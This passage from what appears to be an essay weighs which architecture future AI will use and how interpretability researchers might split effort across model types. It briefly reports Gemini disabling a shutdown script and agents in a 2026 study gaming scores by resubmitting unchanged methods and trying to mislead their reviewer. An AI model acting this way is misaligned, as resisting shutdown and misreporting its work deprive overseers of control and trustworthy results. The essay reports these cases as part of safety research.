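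There isn't much evidence that it did. On Manifold's page, one yes bettor thought that a hybrid such as Jamba should count. Another reported asking Rush about mixtures of experts, and said Rush would accept them as long as the experts were transformers. If other traders agreed, they had little reason to lower the price because of hybrids. Metaculus also asks about "transformer models", which sounds stricter than "Transformer-like", yet its forecasters gave the higher figure.

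Neglect by traders may explain part of the gap. At a price of 64%, anyone sure of yes could have made a 56% profit in under nine months. Traders would probably have looked into that if the profit had been in real money, but it was in play money. At least one trader did give up a bet on no, because they expected researchers to stop searching for architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

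A separate Manifold market, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, shows how hard it is to define "transformer". It counts a hybrid as a transformer only if attention accounts for more than half of the movement of information between tokens, measured by the number of parameters in the relevant layers. It counts linear attention as attention but excludes recurrence.

KDA has "attention" in its name and belongs to the linear-attention family, but it is also recurrent, because it updates a fixed-size state one token at a time. All 93 of Kimi K3's layers qualify if KDA counts as attention, but only 24, or about 26%, do if it counts as recurrence, which would make K3 very unlikely to be a transformer under this rule. As a last resort in unclear cases, the market goes by what the developers call the model.

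The wager's term "Transformer-like" seems loose enough to include a model that keeps a quarter of its attention layers. If so, 98% is more reasonable than 64%, because almost every open-weight model in Raschka's gallery would qualify. Rush would then lose because of the wording, even though most layers of one of the best open models no longer use the mechanism he bet against.

### What closed developers disclose

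All this evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. The strongest models are mostly closed, and outsiders can't count their layers.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 called it a "Transformer-style" model and withheld further details of the architecture, citing competition and safety. Google has said a little more, describing the Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a "large language model", which would fit any design in the table above.

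Even the word "transformer" is less informative than it used to be. Raschka describes Kimi Linear as keeping a transformer backbone, although KDA has replaced most of its full-attention layers. A company could truthfully say that a closed model has a transformer backbone, and outsiders still wouldn't know whether all of its layers use full attention or only a quarter do.

Open models are an imperfect guide to closed ones. A company with fewer chips has more reason to save memory and computing power, so hybrids might be more common among open developers than at the largest American companies. Closed developers may also have adopted similar layers earlier without publishing them. Interpretability researchers at these companies can find out which architecture their models use, but an academic choosing between a transformer and a hybrid has to guess which one resembles today's frontier models,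 and it is harder still to guess which will resemble those built in ten years.

This could also make the wager awkward to settle. If closed models hold most of the records on 1 January 2027, Rush and Frankle will have to rely on what the developers choose to tell them.

### The case for a larger break

Some researchers expect a much bigger change than a new mix of layers. Dubach quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as betting on a new architecture that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, an earlier kind of recurrent network. Dubach agrees that something will replace the transformer, and cites a proof that the compute needed for attention must grow with the square of a text's length unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. But a model can still use less compute by replacing standard attention with a different computation, as KDA does, or by using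 attention in fewer layers, so the proof is a better argument for hybrids than for getting rid of attention.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence at all. One of his arguments concerns errors that build up. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is then

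(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one token in a thousand, the chance of an answer without errors is 37% for 1,000 tokens and under 1% for 5,000. But the formula assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. Language models that reason at length often notice and correct their errors, and they now solve problems that take many thousands of tokens. The argument therefore looks weaker than it did when he made it.

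LeCun's other main argument is that text contains too little of what people and animals learn from the physical world. He would train models on video and other sensory data, and have them predict an abstract representation of the missing parts of the input instead of every pixel. If he's right, language would not be at the core of transformative AI, which would count against Nanda's forecast. Transformative AI might still use transformers, since LeCun and his colleagues have built versions of his alternative, called JEPA, out of vision transformers.

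Another possible change is that models stop reasoning in words. When a language model writes out its reasoning, it reduces a long vector to one token at every step. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits. Developers could let a model pass the vector itself to the next step, or run the vector through the same layers again before the model answers.

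Nanbeige 4.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, goes a short way in this direction by running its 22 layers twice. According to Raschka, its developers found that more passes hardly improved the results but made training much slower and more expensive. This result is discouraging, but it comes from one small model and doesn't rule out the idea. If larger models did reason this way, researchers could no longer read their chain of thought, as Google DeepMind did to work out why Gemini had disabled a shutdown script.

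Text diffusion, which doesn't generate text from left to right, would also be a big change. Potts asked Rush whether it would win him the bet, and Rush wasn't sure. He pointed out that a diffusion model can consist mostly of self-attention in transformer blocks, and said he would have to ask Frankle.

JEPA, hidden reasoning and text diffusion change what a model predicts or the order in which it computes, and developers can build all three from transformer layers. The resulting models might still be harder to interpret than Kimi K3, because many interpretability tools rely on next-token prediction or readable text. So even a correct forecast that transformers will survive doesn't ensure that today's methods will keep working.

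A more radical possibility is that transformative AI could use a design nobody has listed as a candidate, for which there can be no direct evidence. The history of the transformer suggests looking first at components that current models already contain. Recurrent layers are the obvious candidate, since they now make up about three-quarters of the layers in several large models. But the transformer is a single case, and among the 138 entries in Raschka's gallery, only xLSTM 7B replaces attention entirely with recurrent layers.

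### The case for continuity

People have been announcing replacements for the transformer for years. The independent writer Gwern keeps a long list of attempts to make attention more efficient. In mid-2023 he wrote that ordinary transformers remained surprisingly competitive and none of the alternatives had displaced them in more than a few niches.

Rush described a loop that could keep transformers dominant. Transformers work now, so chip designers build support for them into the hardware. This makes transformers cheaper to run than their rivals, so more people use them, and exploring other architectures becomes harder. He thought this was bad in the long term, though perhaps the quickest way to get larger models.

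The cost of a failed experiment also discourages companies from trying new architectures. A commenter on Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* bet yes because they would be surprised if companies paid for a large training run on a new architecture. Potts concluded that the transformer's position depends on training staying expensive. If good models became cheap to train, small labs could try many more designs.

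Kimi K3 counts against the strong form of this argument, that sunk investment stops companies from changing architecture. Moonshot AI paid for a very large training run on a design that keeps standard attention in only a quarter of its layers. However, it first tested the design at 48 billion parameters, and it kept the mixture of experts from its earlier models. Sunk investment seems to have made the company change its architecture one part at a time.

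Hardware may also constrain developers less than Rush feared. Layers such as KDA consist largely of matrix multiplications, which the chips that run transformers already do well. A design that needed a completely different kind of computation would be much harder to adopt.

### How timelines affect the forecast

The sooner transformative AI arrives, the less time there is for anything to replace the transformer. If the leading family of architectures has the same probability *h* of losing its place each year, its chance of surviving for *T* years is

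(1 − *h*)ᵀ.

If *h* is 10%, a figure invented for illustration, a family has a 73% chance of lasting three years and a 12% chance of lasting twenty. Using today's models as stand-ins for transformative AI is therefore reasonable for Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which gives special weight to short timelines, but not for someone who expects transformative AI in the 2050s.

Published forecasts give transformers lower odds of remaining dominant at longer horizons. In January 2025, 62 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* gave an 87% chance that transformer-derived architectures would still lead language modelling in December 2025. In September 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* gave a 63% chance that this model would be transformer-like. In February 2026, the market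 on whether the first artificial general intelligence will be a transformer stood at 44%. The questions use different definitions, and only about ten people had traded on the Manifold question about 2027, so the trend is suggestive at best.

A constant *h* leaves out any dependence between the architecture and the arrival date. LeCun expects language models to fall short, which would delay transformative AI until someone develops a new design. People who expect it within three years usually think present designs are nearly good enough. This dependence makes the difference between short and long timelines larger than the formula suggests.

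AI could also speed up research on architectures. If AI systems take over much of that research, they might test in one year as many ideas as people would have tested in ten. A short timeline would then be weaker evidence that transformative AI will use an architecture like today's, because that depends on how much research happens before it arrives rather than how many years pass.

Even without such help, an architecture that is now an experiment in a small model could be used in one of the largest within a year. For example, Moonshot AI released Kimi Linear in October 2025 and the weights of Kimi K3 nine months later.

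### Modality, family and layer design

**Modality** is the safest of the three to predict, at least over the next few years. Kimi K3 takes text, images and video in a single model, and Z.ai added images to its GLM-5 series with GLM-5.3-Flash. The most capable systems of 2030 will very likely be able to read and write text and process images. Whether they will also control robots is much less certain.

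This confidence is recent. In 2016 a forecaster with good judgement might well have expected transformative AI to come from game-playing agents or robots rather than language models. The details also change more than the general picture does. Google's Gemma 4 12B, from June 2026, has no separate image encoder and feeds images, video and sound directly into its language model. A researcher could have correctly predicted that future systems would accept images and still have specialised in a component that this model lacks.

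**The broad family** is harder to predict. For the next five years or so, a good guess is a deep network that processes tokens, has at least some attention layers, and probably sends each token to a few of many experts. This description fits nearly all of the leading open-weight models and allows for text diffusion and hidden reasoning. For the next twenty years, the record gives little reason to be confident in any family.

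**The exact layer design** is close to unpredictable even a year ahead. MiniMax used linear attention, switched to full attention in M2, and then adopted its own sparse attention in M3. Z.ai put KDA layers in GLM-5.3-Flash, but Raschka's gallery lists none in GLM-5.4. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that Moonshot AI replaced all 24 of K3's full-attention layers in K3.1 Pro, just over three months after releasing K3's weights. Each new layer selects at most 2,048 earlier tokens to attend to, instead of using all of them.

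Developers have also begun to change the residual stream, which most tools for reading a model depend on. In Kimi K3, each layer weights the outputs of earlier layers by attention scores instead of receiving their plain sum. According to Raschka, this improves results slightly and adds about 4% to the cost of training. DeepSeek V4 widened the residual stream, and GLM-5.3-Flash splits it into four parallel ones. The wager and the markets around it are all about attention, so someone who followed only those could have missed these changes.

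## How to divide research effort among model types

Nobody can say with much confidence which architecture transformative AI will use, and findings from one architecture carry over only partly to another, so a natural response is to divide the work among several. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, recommended diversifying AI safety research as a whole. She wanted different teams to work from different assumptions about future systems, so that at least some of the assumptions would be right. In her view, a line of research is worthwhile if it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions.

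Nanda also wants the field to have a diverse portfolio. But neither Krakovna nor Nanda gives a figure for how much effort should go to the less likely option, and that share could be a third or very small in a diverse portfolio.

### A calculation with two architectures

The following calculation is only an illustration, and its probabilities are invented. Suppose transformative AI will use one of two architectures: a favourite, with probability *p*, or an outsider, with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. The field gives a share *x* of its effort to the favourite and the rest to the outsider. Each unit of work on one also counts as a fraction *t* of a unit on the other, so *t* is 0 if nothing carries over and 1 if everything does. The effective effort on each is then

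- favourite: *F* = *x* + *t*(1 − *x*)
- outsider: *O* = (1 − *x*) + *tx*

Suppose also that returns diminish, so that it takes four times the effort to get twice the understanding. The value of the work is then the square root of the effective effort, and its expected value is

*V* = *p*√*F* + *q*√*O*.

When the field moves a little effort from the outsider to the favourite, *F* rises and *O* falls by the same amount. The move is worth making as long as *p*/√*F* is larger than *q*/√*O*. At the best split the two are equal, which means that

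*F*/*O* = *p*²/*q*².

*F* and *O* always add up to 1 + *t*, so the best share for the favourite is

*x* = [(1 + *t*)*p*²/(*p*² + *q*²) − *t*] / (1 − *t*).

If nothing carries over, this reduces to *p*²/(*p*² + *q*²), so the favourite should get 94% of the effort if its probability is 0.8 and 69% if it is 0.6.

As *t* rises, the favourite's share grows, reaching 100% once *t* is at least (*q*/*p*)². At that point all effort goes to the favourite because work on it benefits the outsider enough that working on the outsider directly isn't worthwhile.

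| Probability of the favourite | Best share, *t* = 0 | Best share, *t* = 0.1 | Best share, *t* = 0.3 | All effort to the favourite once *t* reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 69% | 74% | 86% | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 84% | 92% | 100% | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 0.06 |

High transfer weakens the case for hedging. With square-root returns, the earliest work on an architecture is the most valuable. If *t* is 0.2, a field that never studies the outsider still gets about 45% of the understanding it would have gained by studying only the outsider, because the square root of 0.2 is about 0.45.

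With *p* at 0.6 and no transfer, the best split has an expected value 20% higher than putting all the effort into the favourite. If a fifth of the work carries over, the advantage falls to just over 1%. With *p* at 0.8, the advantage is only 3% even with no transfer.

By this reasoning, covering a neglected assumption isn't enough to justify work on it, as Krakovna's rule suggests. A portfolio also covers only the options that somebody thinks to include. Krakovna's list of neglected assumptions, written three years before GPT-3 appeared, included less popular learning algorithms and systems made of separate modules, but not language models.

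### What each position disputes

People who would concentrate on language models think that *p* is high. If *p* is 0.8, studying only language models is the best choice as long as at least about 6% of the work carries over to other types of model. The results on Mamba and on vision-language models suggest that more than 6% carries over, at least to models that produce text.

Joseph could reply that she expects future systems to use both language and vision. In that case *p* and *q* represent the relative importance of the two modalities instead of competing probabilities. If the modalities matter equally, both are 0.5, and the best split is half and half for any *t* below 1. To justify putting most of the effort into language, one would have to argue that most of what people need to understand about future systems will be in the language model, not just that those systems will contain one.

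Even then, a high *t* makes the exact split unimportant. If half the work carries over between two equally important modalities, studying only one reduces the value by about 1%. Joseph's case for urgency therefore depends mostly on *t* being low.

The commenter who compared interpretability to fusion power could accept any values of *p* and *t* and still object to the square root. Suppose interpretability produces nothing useful until the field has put 80% of its present effort into one architecture. Dividing effort 69 to 31 would then fail for both architectures unless enough of the work on one carried over to the other, whereas concentrating on one might succeed.

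People who prefer easy models introduce another quantity, *c*. If a model is *c* times easier to study, one unit of effort on it produces *c* units of progress, of which a fraction *t* carries over. Suppose only the favourite matters. Studying the easier model is still better if

*t* × *c* > 1.

If researchers can explain a one-layer transformer 20 times faster than a language model, they should start with the one-layer model as long as more than 5% of what they learn carries over to the language model. For an image generator that they can explain only twice as fast, more than half would have to carry over.

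However, *t* probably falls as the work goes on. The idea that a small network can add by rotating points on a circle helped people studying Llama, but five more years spent on that network would mostly reveal facts about that network. This is a reason to study an easy model first and then move on.

### Measuring what carries over

Existing comparisons of transformers and Mamba measure how well tools and findings carried over, but not how much labour they saved, so they don't provide a value for *t*. Estimating *t* would require timing the work. Suppose a team takes ten weeks to explain how a transformer recalls facts. One new team then studies recall in a hybrid model from scratch and also takes ten weeks, while another starts from the transformer results and takes four. The earlier work saved six weeks out of ten, so *t* is about 0.6 for this problem.

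The test needs separate teams because nobody can forget what they already know about transformers. It should cover several problems because *t* will vary from problem to problem. The Allen Institute's hybrid and its transformer would be a good pair of models, since the same developer trained both.

Until somebody does this, the field has to choose without knowing *t*, and overestimating *t* loses more value than underestimating it. When *p* is 0.6, researchers who put everything into the favourite because they expect a lot to carry over lose 17% of the achievable value if nothing does. Those who split their effort 69 to 31 because they expect no transfer lose less than 1% if half the work carries over. With *p* at 0.8, the corresponding losses are 3% and a little under 1%.

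Uncertainty about *t* is a reason to hedge when the favourite is only slightly ahead. If *p* is 0.6 and the field thinks *t* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, it should give the favourite about 73% of its effort, which is close to the best share when nothing carries over (*t* = 0).

Under the same assumptions, knowing *t* in advance would raise the expected value by about 0.4%, as much as the field would gain from 0.8% more effort. For 300 researchers over five years, that extra effort is 12 person-years. A few timed comparisons should take much less. They would be worth more to a field that had already put all its effort into the favourite, because its allocation would need more correction.

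### Returns, timing and the size of the budget

The square root is a guess. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that returns to a research field are usually logarithmic, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount of progress. Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, so later gains take more effort. He gives the example of new drugs approved in the United States, whose number has grown roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially.

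Logarithmic returns favour hedging much more. With no transfer, the best share for each architecture equals its probability, so one with a 20% chance gets 20% of the effort instead of 6%. The field should put everything into the likelier architecture only once *t* reaches *q*/*p*, which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.8 and 0.67 when *p* is 0.6.

There is some evidence for using a square root in a young field. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) examines how the number of first-rate contributors to nineteenth-century mathematics and physics grew with the total number of contributors. A logarithm fitted well except in the early phases of each discipline, where a square root seemed to fit better. Mechanistic interpretability is in an early phase, but Cotton-Barratt questions whether the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of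 progress, and a nineteenth-century pattern may not hold for a field that depends on GPUs.

The calculation also leaves out time. Researchers don't need to do in advance what they can do quickly once a new architecture arrives. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same institute, uses the term "nearsightedness" for the difficulty of planning for distant risks. Someone who starts early may choose the wrong problem, or spend years on something that later tools would make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

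Ord was writing about AI risks that he placed mostly 25 to 35 years ahead, and the advice to wait is much weaker if transformative AI is only a few years away. He also gave a reason to start early, which he called serial depth. Some research has to be done in order, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, however many people they hire. Ord was unsure how much of a head start such research needs, but his examples from business suggested a couple of years at most.

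Even a short delay in studying a new architecture could matter. If learning to trace causal effects through a recurrent state takes a year regardless of team size, researchers who began when Kimi Linear appeared would have finished after Kimi K3 was in use. Effort reserved for architectures outside the mainstream should therefore go first to work that adding people can't speed up, such as training specialists and developing basic concepts, and only later to cataloguing the circuits in one experimental model.

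The calculation also takes the total budget for interpretability as given. Barez and colleagues warn that spending too much on mechanistic interpretability could leave AI systems less safe overall if it takes resources from behavioural safeguards or safety training. They note that cross-layer transcoders, a more elaborate version of the transcoders used on Gemma 3, can already take thousands of GPU-hours to train for a 9-billion-parameter language model. They say that before making a large investment, investors should estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the same resources.

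Past successes can mislead someone deciding how to divide research effort. If results grow with the square root of effort, the next unit of effort produces only half as much as the average unit so far. Extending the work to another architecture partly avoids these diminishing returns, because researchers start again with easier problems, but only if that architecture has a reasonable chance of mattering. Barez and colleagues offer no formula for these decisions, and describe dividing resources among different styles of interpretability as a nontechnical open challenge.

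### The field and the individual

An individual researcher can choose only where to add their own work, not how the field divides its effort. Suppose 95 people study the favourite and 5 study the outsider, with *p* at 0.6 and no transfer between the two model types. The next person adds nearly three times as much value by studying the outsider, even though it is less likely to matter. If a fifth of the work carries over, the outsider's advantage falls to about 21%. With the same transfer but *p* at 0.8, the next person adds over 50% more value by studying the favourite.

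Two people who agree about *p* and *t* can therefore both be right to choose different models, because one chose earlier. They may also have different skills. Someone who would be three times as productive with language models should study them even in the case that most favours the outsider.

Philosophers of science have studied this problem for decades. Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) examines how the rational choice for each scientist can differ from the best choice for the scientific community. If every scientist works on the best-supported theory, nobody develops the alternative, which might turn out to be right.

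Researchers' desire for credit can help spread effort across model types. *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, an online summary of Kitcher's argument, explains that scientists who want credit will choose neglected but plausible ideas more often than scientists who care only about the truth, because pioneers get more recognition. In interpretability, this could draw people to robot models or hybrids. But it works only if reviewers and employers value pioneering work, and many jobs in the field are at companies that want to understand their own language models.

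Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division depends on institutions as well as individual choices of this kind. He points out that it is hard in practice to move scientists from one method to another, which makes training and recruitment important. An interpretability researcher can apply activation patching to a robot model fairly easily, but may need a year to learn how to run a robot and tell whether a failure came from a bad plan or a faulty motor.

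Funders can also take on risks that individuals can't. If an architecture outside the mainstream has a 40% chance of mattering, a student who spends a doctorate on it runs a 60% risk of having studied the wrong one. A funder who supports ten such students across several architectures can expect some of them to have studied one that matters, and can judge each student by the quality of the work instead of by whether the architecture succeeded.

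### Whether AI agents make porting cheap

If AI agents could adapt tools to a new architecture in a few days, there would be much less reason to hedge. The best recent evidence comes from a related kind of research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of fixing ten known problems in small open-weight models, including sycophancy and deception. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent repeated the following steps for up to 48 hours:

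1. It read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results.
2. It proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it.
3. It trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU.
4. It received a score on several safety benchmarks and tried again.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the GPU, while the people were paid $150.

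The agents did not port interpretability tools to a new architecture. Their closest work was on jailbreaks, where they used several methods, including a technique from interpretability research that edits the direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

Some porting work has a reliable score for agents to improve. They could adjust a tuned lens until it predicted the next token well, or look for a shortcut whose estimates match the effects of real activation patching. Other work lacks one. An agent that judged the results only by reconstruction would have counted the autoencoder trained on π0.5's averaged activations as a success, although it made the robot fail.

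Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that checked its proposal. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from the cheating attempts.

Honest mistakes may be harder to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of tasks that are hard to supervise, and that agents could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Explaining what a circuit does seems to be such a task. Barez and colleagues add that when one model labels every feature, a flaw in its judgement affects all the labels.

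They recommend that people check a random sample of the explanations, such as 5%, and that researchers test automated tools on features they already understand. Small networks with known algorithms would be useful for these tests. If an agent claims to have adapted a circuit-finding tool to hybrids, researchers could first check whether the tool finds the right algorithm in a tiny hybrid that does modular addition.

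Agents may also do worse on neglected architectures because less has been written about them. In a test on sycophancy by Chen and colleagues, agents closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score when given a survey of earlier research and 21% without it, though this was a single run. Agents working on the same problem also tended to settle on the training method that dominated the literature. The interpretability literature is mostly about transformers.

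In the calculation, making porting easier has the same effect as raising *t*. Suppose a fifth of the work carries over by itself, and agents can do 60% of the rest with almost no human effort. People then have to redo only 32% of the work, so *t* is effectively 0.68. With *p* at 0.6, that is enough to change the best choice from splitting effort to putting all of it into the favourite. Nobody knows whether 60% is realistic, and agents don't reduce the cost of the GPUs. A field that relied on agents would also need some people who understood the new architecture well enough to check the results.

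### Questions to answer before choosing a model

Few researchers will ever calculate *p* or *t*, but anyone about to spend a year on a model can answer some simpler questions.

1. What is the work for? A team that wants to know whether a particular assistant is safe to release has to study that assistant. A team that wants to know how networks store facts can choose from hundreds of models.
2. Who will provide the weights? Researchers outside a company usually need an open-weight model. A study of how a mechanism develops also needs copies saved during training, which Barez and colleagues say are difficult to obtain.
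3. Which tools already run on it? It makes sense to spend the first week repeating a known result, such as finding where the model recalls a fact. If that fails, the project is partly about building tools and needs a longer schedule.
4. What would prove an explanation wrong? Chess positions and drawn shapes come with answers. Without anything comparable, researchers should decide in advance which intervention would count against their explanation.
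5. Where else should the result hold? Naming a second model before starting, and predicting what will happen there, turns a hope of transfer into a test.
6. Who else is working on it, and would they get there anyway? Cotton-Barratt points out that if one person doesn't do a piece of research now, somebody else will probably do it later. The contribution is then the time saved, which may be a few weeks for a popular language model and several years for a robot controller that nobody else has opened.
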